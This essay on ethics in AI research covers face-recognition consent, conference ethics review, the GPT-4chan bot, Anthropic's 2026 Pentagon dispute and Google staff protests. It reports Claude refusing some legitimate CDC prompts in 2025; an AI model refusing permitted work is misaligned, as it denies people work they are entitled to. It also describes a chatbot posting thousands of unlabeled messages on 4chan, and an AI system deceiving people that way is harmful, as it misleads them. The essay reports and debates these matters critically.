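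Ethnicity recognition does not have the scientific weakness that made the Harrisburg paper easy to reject. Uyghurs do differ somewhat from Tibetans and Koreans in appearance, on average, and the program in the Wiley article did much better than chance. A more accurate program would be worse for Uyghurs, because the police would miss fewer of them. Errors would also hurt people, mainly those wrongly flagged, but fixing them would not answer the main objection. Critics of the article had to argue that scientifically sound research can be unethical, and publishers were much less willing to act on that argument. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Springer Nature only had to decline a manuscript, while Wiley had to withdraw an article it had already published.

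### Faces collected without asking

Consent also became an issue for researchers who studied face recognition in general. They train and test their programs on large collections of photographs. IAPP's *Facial recognition study highlights privacy impact* summarizes a review of 130 such collections made over 43 years, which found that researchers gradually stopped asking people for permission. Collecting pictures from the internet was cheaper than inviting volunteers to a studio, and the pictures were more realistic.

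In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey launched MegaPixels, a website that listed these collections and who used them. He found that the users included companies that worked on military projects in China, according to a *Nature* article quoted by KIM HfG Karlsruhe, the research group where he was a fellow. That year Microsoft withdrew a collection of about ten million pictures of public figures, many of them journalists and academics who had never been asked for consent. Duke University withdrew video of students walking across its campus, which researchers had used to recognize the same person across cameras.

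By the time Microsoft and Duke withdrew their collections, other people had copies. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that cited three well-known collections, including these two, and found researchers still using the withdrawn data. Withdrawal marked the collections as disreputable, but researchers who already had the files could still decide for themselves whether to use them.

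In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI, two thirds of them from Europe and North America. About 40% thought researchers should get informed consent before using someone's face in a dataset, while more than half thought this unnecessary. Respondents generally supported police use of face recognition in criminal investigations, but many were uneasy about live surveillance in schools and workplaces. Four in ten wanted a ban on real-time use in public places, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. ID Tech Wire found little consensus in the answers.

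About half of the survey's respondents accepted the practice that had led Microsoft and Duke to take down their collections. They judged uses of face recognition partly by who was watching whom, and they judged the research itself more leniently. Matthew Turk, the president of a computer science institute in Chicago, raised this difference between research and its uses in a conference talk the same year, *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?* (2020). He asked face and gesture researchers whether it was ethical to do work that others might later use unethically.

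### The case for detecting people

The best defense of ordinary vision research is that finding people in images saves lives. A driverless car must recognize pedestrians to avoid hitting them. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* reviews attempts to identify people at risk by their movements or expressions. Geneticists use face analysis as a clinical tool, according to *Privacy, bias and the clinical use of facial recognition technology*, which reports a survey of geneticists about the privacy risks. A taboo on all research that extracts data about people would stop this work along with surveillance research.

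Kalluri and colleagues conclude that a small shift in applications would not be enough and that the field must rethink its foundations, though they do not ask for a ban. They say little about how researchers should then develop technology for cars. Their list of surveillance terms treats safety patents and police patents alike, although most people would want the safety technology.

The defense covers some projects much better than others. A car has to detect people in the road, but not identify them. A geneticist examines one patient, who can consent. Neither needs the identification and tracking required to follow a named person from camera to camera across a city. Researchers could accept work on detection and still refuse to work on identifying people or their ethnicity. This line would be imperfect, because identification systems also use detectors, and a company can add identification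 later.

Joseph Redmon, a prominent researcher, decided that no such line was enough. He had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular program that detects many kinds of object in video, including people, in real time. In a 2018 paper on its third version, he joked uneasily about what Google, Facebook and the armed forces would do with such detectors. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

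Other developers released a fourth version of YOLO that April and a fifth in June. They didn't need Redmon's cooperation because he had published his code. His exit ended his own contributions and gave other researchers an example to discuss, but it did not visibly slow the technology. It may also have left the later versions to people who worry less about how others use them.

Students who stay may find the subject hard to raise. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe their experience as AI graduate students at American universities. They recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months and looked for common themes. Early in their degrees, they had read the study by Kalluri and colleagues while news reports were describing military uses of computer vision. They began asking colleagues how they reconciled their research with what the study and the news described.

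The three students wrote that their questions "felt impermissible" in many of the places where they worked, though nobody punished them for asking. Fellow students were curious but distant. Senior researchers kindly advised them to build "ethical" versions of the same technology, and some warned that becoming known as the "ethics person" would make others overlook their technical skills.

Three students' study of their own discomfort can't show how common it is, and other students may have been received more warmly. But their account fits the uneven pattern of the other cases. Researchers could sign a letter against the Harrisburg paper at little risk because few of their colleagues would defend it, while the students were questioning work that their advisers did every day.

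## Ethics review at conferences and the GPT-4chan letter

Students who question a colleague's work in conversation depend on that colleague's patience. Reviewers have more power because they can help keep a paper out of the few selective conferences on which AI researchers build their careers. Since 2020, one of the most prestigious, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), has checked papers for ethical problems as well as technical errors. Conferences have no such power over people who never submit papers, so when a YouTuber released an offensive chatbot in 2022, researchers condemned him in an open letter.

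### Holding back GPT-2

AI researchers generally expect one another to publish their methods, and many also share their code and trained models. The research company OpenAI departed from that custom in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

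Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that outsiders could not check its results. In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the full-sized model, so OpenAI had delayed public access by about six months. Still, many researchers accepted publishing a paper while withholding the model. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed conference authors that autumn for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They found that 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share trained models. 59% supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication.

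### What authors wrote about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to add a statement on the paper's "broader impact", covering harms as well as benefits. The organizers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but might reject one for ethical reasons. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that this combination was confusing. The two rules are compatible, since a conference can judge research without judging its impact statement, but an author who frankly described a danger would draw the reviewers' attention to it.

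Most authors wrote little. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of authors, and 25% of theorists, effectively opted out, some by writing just "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

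Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Authors mentioned efficiency in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24% and privacy in 19%. Some discussed only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. One team closed by conceding that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That is equally true of thousands of other papers and gives the team no reason to do anything differently.

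In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors marked whether they had discussed possible harms. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) found such a discussion in only 32.9% of that year's papers. Of the 231 discussions it analyzed, 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm and five described one the authors had carried out. In 14% of the discussions, the authors attributed the danger to malicious users, much as the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews passed responsibility to the next person in the chain.

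### From a flag to a rejection

NeurIPS also began a separate ethics review in 2020, which can keep a paper out of the conference. It works in four steps:

1. A technical reviewer, whose main job is to judge the science, flags a paper by ticking a box.
2. The organizers send it to ethics reviewers, who are volunteers with expertise in subjects such as privacy, discrimination or law.
3. The ethics reviewers comment and suggest changes, and the authors can reply.
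4. The technical reviewers take the comments into account. In serious cases the program chairs, who run the conference, can reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors make changes.

In 2020 the ethics reviewers examined 13 papers. The chairs rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). VentureBeat (2020) also reported the four rejections. The chairs accepted only two unconditionally, but the organizers had sent the ethics reviewers only papers that were likely to be accepted on technical grounds.

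| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Rejected on ethical grounds | Accepted on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,000 | | 4 | 7 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 | 8 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | | |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | | |

In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those likely to be rejected anyway, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually got in. The organizers also rejected a paper from the separate datasets track, partly on ethical grounds.

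When conferences accept papers conditionally, the conditions often concern how researchers treated the people they studied. NAACL, a language-processing conference, conditionally accepted seven papers in 2021 and mostly asked authors to clarify how they had handled research on human subjects, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Organizers, like the publishers that retracted face-recognition papers over consent, find it easier to judge a study's procedures than its future uses.

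### How reliable the flags are

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees were responding to something in the papers. But only one committee flagged each of the other 39 papers, so whether those were flagged depended on who read them.

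The ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the flagged papers that two of them read, and both found no ethical issue in about a third. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked them. Others missed serious cases, so the organizers searched the submissions for words linked to surveillance and for datasets that their creators had withdrawn, such as Duke University's video of students.

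NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Reviewers also flagged papers they considered bad, so the difference does not show that flags reduced a paper's chances of acceptance.

In 2022, reviewers for the NeurIPS main track flagged 115 papers without choosing a category of concern. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji et al., 2022) reports that 103 of these had no apparent ethical problem. The next year, reviewers in that track had to name a concern, and the overall rate of flags there fell only because unexplained flags disappeared. Flags with a stated concern rose from under 3% of submissions to 3.2%. In the datasets track, the rate fell from 25% to 11%. NeurIPS (2023) saw the lower overall rate of flags as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, which may be true of the datasets track.

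### What authors do after a flag

Even a well-founded flag often has little effect on the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, another leading conference, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Reviewers there flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The team found later versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern, 153 had mainly changed how they discussed it, and only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests, consent from participants or the removal of identifying details.

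Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded points while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author called peer review "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, so their views may not be typical.

The 17% may understate the effect of flags, because the study could not count authors who abandoned a project. The other 83% did not necessarily ignore good advice. If ICLR's flags are as unreliable as those at NeurIPS in 2021, some of these authors had nothing to fix. Others had finished collecting data and running experiments before anyone objected.

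Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review projects earlier and require authors to disclose previous ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern. This reassessment is essential because a careless flag could otherwise follow a paper from one conference to the next.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in 2023. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". It also says researchers should not use surveillance to predict race, sexuality or other protected characteristics, a rule that would cover the article on recognizing Uyghur faces.

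The surveillance rule is much easier to apply than the weapons rule, because a reader can see what a program predicts. The weapons rule's phrase "primary goal" has the same weakness as "principal purpose" in Google's 2018 principles. A researcher who improves the tracking of vehicles in aerial video can truthfully say that her goal is better tracking, whatever an air force does with it. The organizers did not report rejecting any paper for making weapons deadlier in their public accounts of the reviews from 2021 to 2023.

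NeurIPS can revoke a publication, remove someone from its reviewing system, name them to other conferences, inform their employer and impose sanctions at future meetings, but in practice the organizers are gentler. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the process is not punitive, that rejection is rare, and that it has invited revised resubmissions of papers rejected for gross violations. It does not publicly label flagged papers. This protects authors from mistaken flags, but it also means that a flag carries almost no stigma, since few colleagues hear about it.

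### The bot on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher could reach an audience without a conference through his YouTube channel about AI. He was also chief technology officer of DeepJudge. In 2022 he further trained GPT-J, a freely available language model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism. He then let the new model, GPT-4chan, post on 4chan, where it produced more than 30,000 messages that were not labeled as coming from a bot.

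Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face restricted access after more than 1,000 downloads. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment with the bot "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said his company would probably have tried to discourage it, according to Fortune (2022).

Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich organized a letter of condemnation. It had 360 signatories by July 5, and AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* lists DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among their employers. Liang was a program chair of NeurIPS in 2021. Iason Gabriel, who chaired its ethics review in 2020, and Samy Bengio, one of the review's two chairs in 2021, also signed.

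The signatories accepted that researchers might reasonably train a model on hateful text to detect or study toxic speech. They objected that Kilcher had deployed his bot deceptively, which in their view met no test of reasonableness, and they wrote that his actions "deserve censure". They did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model or ask anyone to punish him.

Kilcher described the episode as a prank. He repeatedly asked critics for a concrete example of harm and said he was "being elegantly ignored". The question was reasonable, because a board already full of hatred may not have become noticeably worse. But deceiving people can be wrong without measurable damage, and a university researcher would normally need an ethics board's approval before experimenting on strangers in this way.

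Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called a letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Kilcher did face hundreds of critics, many with prestigious employers. The signatories had also acknowledged that their field lacked shared norms for releasing such models, so it was awkward to censure him for breaking them. They could reply that honesty toward the people in an experiment was not a new norm.

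The letter was hardly censorship, because criticism does not stop anyone from speaking. Hugging Face's decision came closer, though the company limited only what it hosted, and Kilcher could distribute the model elsewhere. A dominant hosting site can still make unpopular research much harder to find, including research that the signatories would have defended.

The restriction also came after people had downloaded the model, and Hugging Face could not recall their copies. Vee (2022) notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and use it to produce more of the same language. OpenAI had kept some control over GPT-2 by deciding before publication how to release it.

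### Whom each sanction reaches

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Whom it hurts most | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Conference organizers | Students and academics who need papers | Submit elsewhere or post the paper online |
| Delisting | A hosting site | Developers without their own audience | Use another site or existing copies |
| Retraction | A publisher | Authors who rely on their publication record | Keep using the published method |
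| Public letter | Any group of colleagues | People who want the signatories' respect | Rely on a different audience |
| Exclusion | Conference organizers | Researchers who need to publish and meet peers there | Take a job that doesn't require publishing |

All of these sanctions except delisting work mainly through reputation among researchers, so they most affect people early in an academic career. A doctoral student may need a NeurIPS paper to get a job. Kilcher already had a job and an audience, and the controversy may even have brought him viewers.

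Conferences have some influence over companies. In 2020, 39% of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and Google alone contributed to 13%. A company that lost access to the conference would find it harder to recruit and to impress other researchers. But companies choose which projects to publish, and they can sell products that no reviewer has seen. Palantir doesn't need a conference's approval to expand Maven, and intelligence agencies can classify their work.

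Two people with the same skills can face very different scrutiny. A researcher who submits a paper on tracking faces between cameras may get questions from reviewers about consent and misuse. Someone who builds a similar system for a police contractor and never submits a paper avoids that review, though colleagues who know about the work may still object.

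## Pentagon contracts and resignations in 2026

Defense contracts don't go through conference peer review, so reviewers had no part in the largest dispute over military AI since Project Maven. In February 2026 one company refused to let the Pentagon use its model for two purposes, and the government tried to shut it out of federal business. Eight other companies, including Google, then agreed to put AI on classified military networks. About 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse.

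### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already a willing military supplier. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

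In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). One was "mass domestic surveillance". US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. The other was "fully autonomous weapons", which "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

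He objected to surveillance on moral grounds, and a better model would only strengthen that objection. His concern about autonomous weapons was mainly safety, because he thought current AI was too unreliable to run them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. People who signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons promised never to support them, whereas Anthropic could drop its exception once the technology improved.

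Both exceptions are also narrow. The surveillance rule protects Americans but does little for people of other nationalities. A weapon that gives an officer thirty seconds to cancel before it fires arguably still has a human in the loop, so Amodei's definition might not cover it.

### The Pentagon's response

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger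 to national security and as essential to it.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the supply chain designation formal on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

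The government had a serious argument, though it made it badly on social media. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a think tank close to the administration, that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had told his department in December that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander would reasonably object to that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

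A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a ban on both would barely have restricted it. But the Pentagon and Anthropic probably meant different things by surveillance. Buying location records and searching them with AI is lawful, so the Pentagon could do it under its own clause, but Amodei gave it as his main example of what Claude should not be used for.

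### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it stops working as it should.

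| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's order, the ban on contractors and the designation under the older law |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the ban on contractors and the designation under the older law, and blocked Trump's order |
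| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press. Their only justification was a four-page memorandum describing Anthropic as increasingly hostile "through the press". Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

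The majority in Washington focused more on future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each one through training, and the judges wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

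The two courts mostly agreed about the statutes, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed about motive, partly because Lin was also judging the president's order and the ban on selling Claude to contractors. That ban is hard to explain as a precaution for military systems, since it covered even a contractor's payroll department. Excluding Claude from military systems is easier to defend, because a customer may reasonably want a supplier that accepts its terms. But the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier.

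Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

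It is not clear how much the refusal has cost Anthropic. More than 100 business customers asked the company about the government's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but her injunction suspended most of the measures within a month.

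### Who took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Google had signed one by April 28. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to use their AI on classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

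Not all of these companies replaced Anthropic, since Oracle and Amazon are mainly there as cloud providers and Nvidia is best known for chips. The most likely substitutes for Claude are the models of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, and perhaps those of Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. OpenAI and SpaceX were already military suppliers, and the new agreements widened what the Pentagon could do with their tools, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, removed Claude from its Pentagon platforms.

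Officials did not publish the contracts' values or say which models would run first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). They said that having several suppliers would keep the department from depending on any one of them. If another company objects, the Pentagon can easily move the work to a competitor that already has access to its networks.

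### What the contracts allow

The published fragments of these agreements differ in how firmly they limit the customer.

| Supplier | Wording | What the supplier can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | "Prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Complain, sue or end the contract, if it learns of the breach |
| Google, April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose", with a statement that the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance | Unclear, because the contract is not public |
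| All eight companies, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's announcement | Unclear, because the contracts are not public |

The difference between "prohibited" and "not intended for" matters in any contract. If a lease prohibits parties, the landlord can act against a tenant who holds one. If the lease only describes the apartment as "not intended for" parties, the tenant can argue that they are allowed. Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'* reports that Google's spokesperson quoted the clause as reassurance and said that Google supports government agencies on both classified and unclassified projects. The phrase "not intended for" may offer more protection if other parts of the contract support it.

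A contract clause allowing "any lawful purpose" makes the law the only firm limit, and government lawyers interpret that law first. Courts can correct them, but only if someone brings a case, and people rarely know that an agency has searched their records on a classified network. What the clause permits would also change if Congress changed the law, for example by banning the purchase of location data or allowing fully autonomous weapons.

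Human approval can be a formality, so a contractual promise of human oversight also means little unless it specifies how much time and information the officer must have.

A supplier can enforce a red line only if it has a clear rule, a way to discover a breach, and a way to respond. Anthropic had only some of these. According to the district court's order, the company's restrictions were purely contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or read the risk scores recorded by the monitoring tool in the military version of Claude. The Pentagon fought for months over a rule that it could have broken without Anthropic's knowledge. Perhaps officials expected to obey the rule, or thought a leak would expose them if they did not. They may also have cared more about the principle that a supplier should not write such rules.

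Anthropic could have enforced its rules only by training Claude to refuse. A refusal is a much stronger limit than a contract clause, but a model can refuse by mistake. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A soldier can't wait for the supplier to correct such a mistake, so making a red line more enforceable also gives the Pentagon a better argument for rejecting it.

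OpenAI said its own deal included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a February 27 message to his staff that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge of a competitor, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the contract.

### Arguing inside Google

During 2026, Google's employees tried both changing the company and leaving it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses "voice" and "exit", and described how people use them when an organization disappoints its members or customers. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, so the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. But if the people who care most leave first, nobody as determined remains to complain. Loyalty can delay their departure and give voice more time to work.

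Employees began by voicing their objections. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court. On April 27, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai not to offer the company's AI for classified military work. They wrote that such systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". By other counts, about 600 people signed. In 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, had signed a letter urging an end to military contracts, as GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported.

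The 2026 letter objected to all classified work, not only to weapons. This was a sensible target, because employees can't object to what a customer is doing if they can't find out about it. It also left Google little room to compromise, because the company could not do classified work and still satisfy the signatories. News of the deal was out by the next day. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day.

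Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, spent months lobbying in private before he left, he writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on July 15. He made his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and sought support from prominent researchers at a conference, including Yoshua Bengio. In his own time he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government AI contracts, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. When others did not reply, he wrote directly to the chief executive. Turner says that nobody evaluated his framework, and that Google gave in after senior managers had insisted it would not.

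Dean was sympathetic enough to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner's account is one-sided, and Dean may have argued against the deal in ways that Turner did not see. Still, Turner could not get the company to discuss his terms, even though he had unusual access and a written alternative.

Turner anticipated the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his framework. Anthropic's experience suggests that it would have, at least if Google had proposed the framework alone. But Hegseth's greatest leverage in February was that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all insisted on the same two exceptions, he would have had to accept them or use weaker models. No company could count on the others to hold out, so each had a reason to sign first.

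### The case Google's leaders made

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told staff after the deal that the company's AI principles "haven't changed", according to Turner. That is hard to reconcile with Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025, unless he meant they had not changed since then. Hassabis also argued that Google should work with Western democracies and that they needed to beat China.

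The argument for leaving restraint of the Pentagon to the courts and Congress has considerable merit, as it did when critics of Google's staff made it in 2018. Employees who trust those institutions may see no need for a company to add its own rules. Google also says that it oversees its public-sector work.

Turner replied that a company can work with democracies without giving in to every demand of one president. Amodei, who is not a critic of military AI, would agree. He has written of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and his company refused the Chinese-linked customers that Dunford had accused American firms of courting. Because people on both sides accept the argument for defending democracies, it doesn't settle the dispute about contract terms, which is over whether a democracy's suppliers may set limits that its laws do not.

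Google DeepMind is based in London, and many of its researchers are not American. An American engineer who dislikes the Pentagon's policies can vote against the government that makes them, but most of her London colleagues can influence the contract only through the company.

### What leaving cost and achieved

Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October. Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through electrical grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she stopped work, using sick leave and vacation. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer expected the company's technology to do more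 good than harm.

Liguori opposed the Pentagon contract and, more broadly, the race to build general-purpose AI under present political conditions, so Google could not have kept her by rewriting a clause in the contract. Turner's demands were narrower, and a company that wanted to keep him could at least have discussed them. Other researchers resigned from AI companies that autumn over a separate issue, their fear of human extinction.

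Resigning gave Turner and Liguori more freedom to speak. Turner argued mostly in private while he worked at Google, and after leaving he published a long essay that named the executives he had lobbied. Hirschman treated exit as the quieter option, because a customer who changes brands usually explains nothing to the manufacturer. But a well-known researcher who resigns over a matter of conscience attracts far more attention, at least briefly, than one who complains.

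Employees who stay have reasons to be cautious about speaking out. Israel Wolman (2026) reported on the Hebrew news site ynet that DeepMind staff considered the oversight of military uses inadequate and feared that criticism would hurt their careers. Technology companies also generally require employees to keep business information confidential, even after they leave, and anyone with a security clearance who describes classified work risks prosecution. These rules did not stop Turner from describing conversations about ethics, but they make it risky for anybody to publish the text of the Pentagon agreement, which outsiders would need to judge whether Google's assurances are sound.

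As far as the public record shows, none of these resignations changed the contract, but they may have affected who does the work. DeepMind lost a safety researcher who had written a set of contract limits, and his colleagues will find it a little harder to propose another set. Hirschman would have expected this. If Google's critics keep leaving, its managers will hear fewer objections and may conclude that the staff have accepted the deal.

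Anthropic, as a supplier, also had to choose between exit and voice. It argued with the Pentagon in private, then in public, and offered to leave in an orderly way. The government responded by making exit expensive. Other companies probably learned more from that response than from Amodei's arguments. The lesson discourages both exit and voice, because a supplier that is afraid to leave has little reason to expect its customer to listen.

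Yet Anthropic's refusal had more visible effects than anything Google's employees did. The company did not have to provide Claude for the two uses, the courts made hundreds of pages of internal correspondence and argument public, and a Pentagon spokesman publicly disavowed both uses, though his statement does not bind the department.

### The union

DeepMind's British staff wanted a say that did not depend on a manager's goodwill. In early May they voted to unionize and began trying to form the first union at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

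According to The Verge Today (2026), some Google workers wanted the company to commit not to develop weapons or take contracts that harm or surveil people. They also asked to negotiate over uses of AI that affect their jobs, and to have the right to abstain from projects that violate their "personal moral or ethical standards". This right would let an engineer leave a project without leaving the company.

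Google's staff have a better chance of winning the right to refuse tasks than the commitment on weapons. British law protects strikers mainly in disputes about their own employment, such as their pay, duties or conditions. A rule about which tasks an engineer must accept fits that description much better than a rule about which customers Google may serve. Google could argue that its choice of customers is not a union matter.

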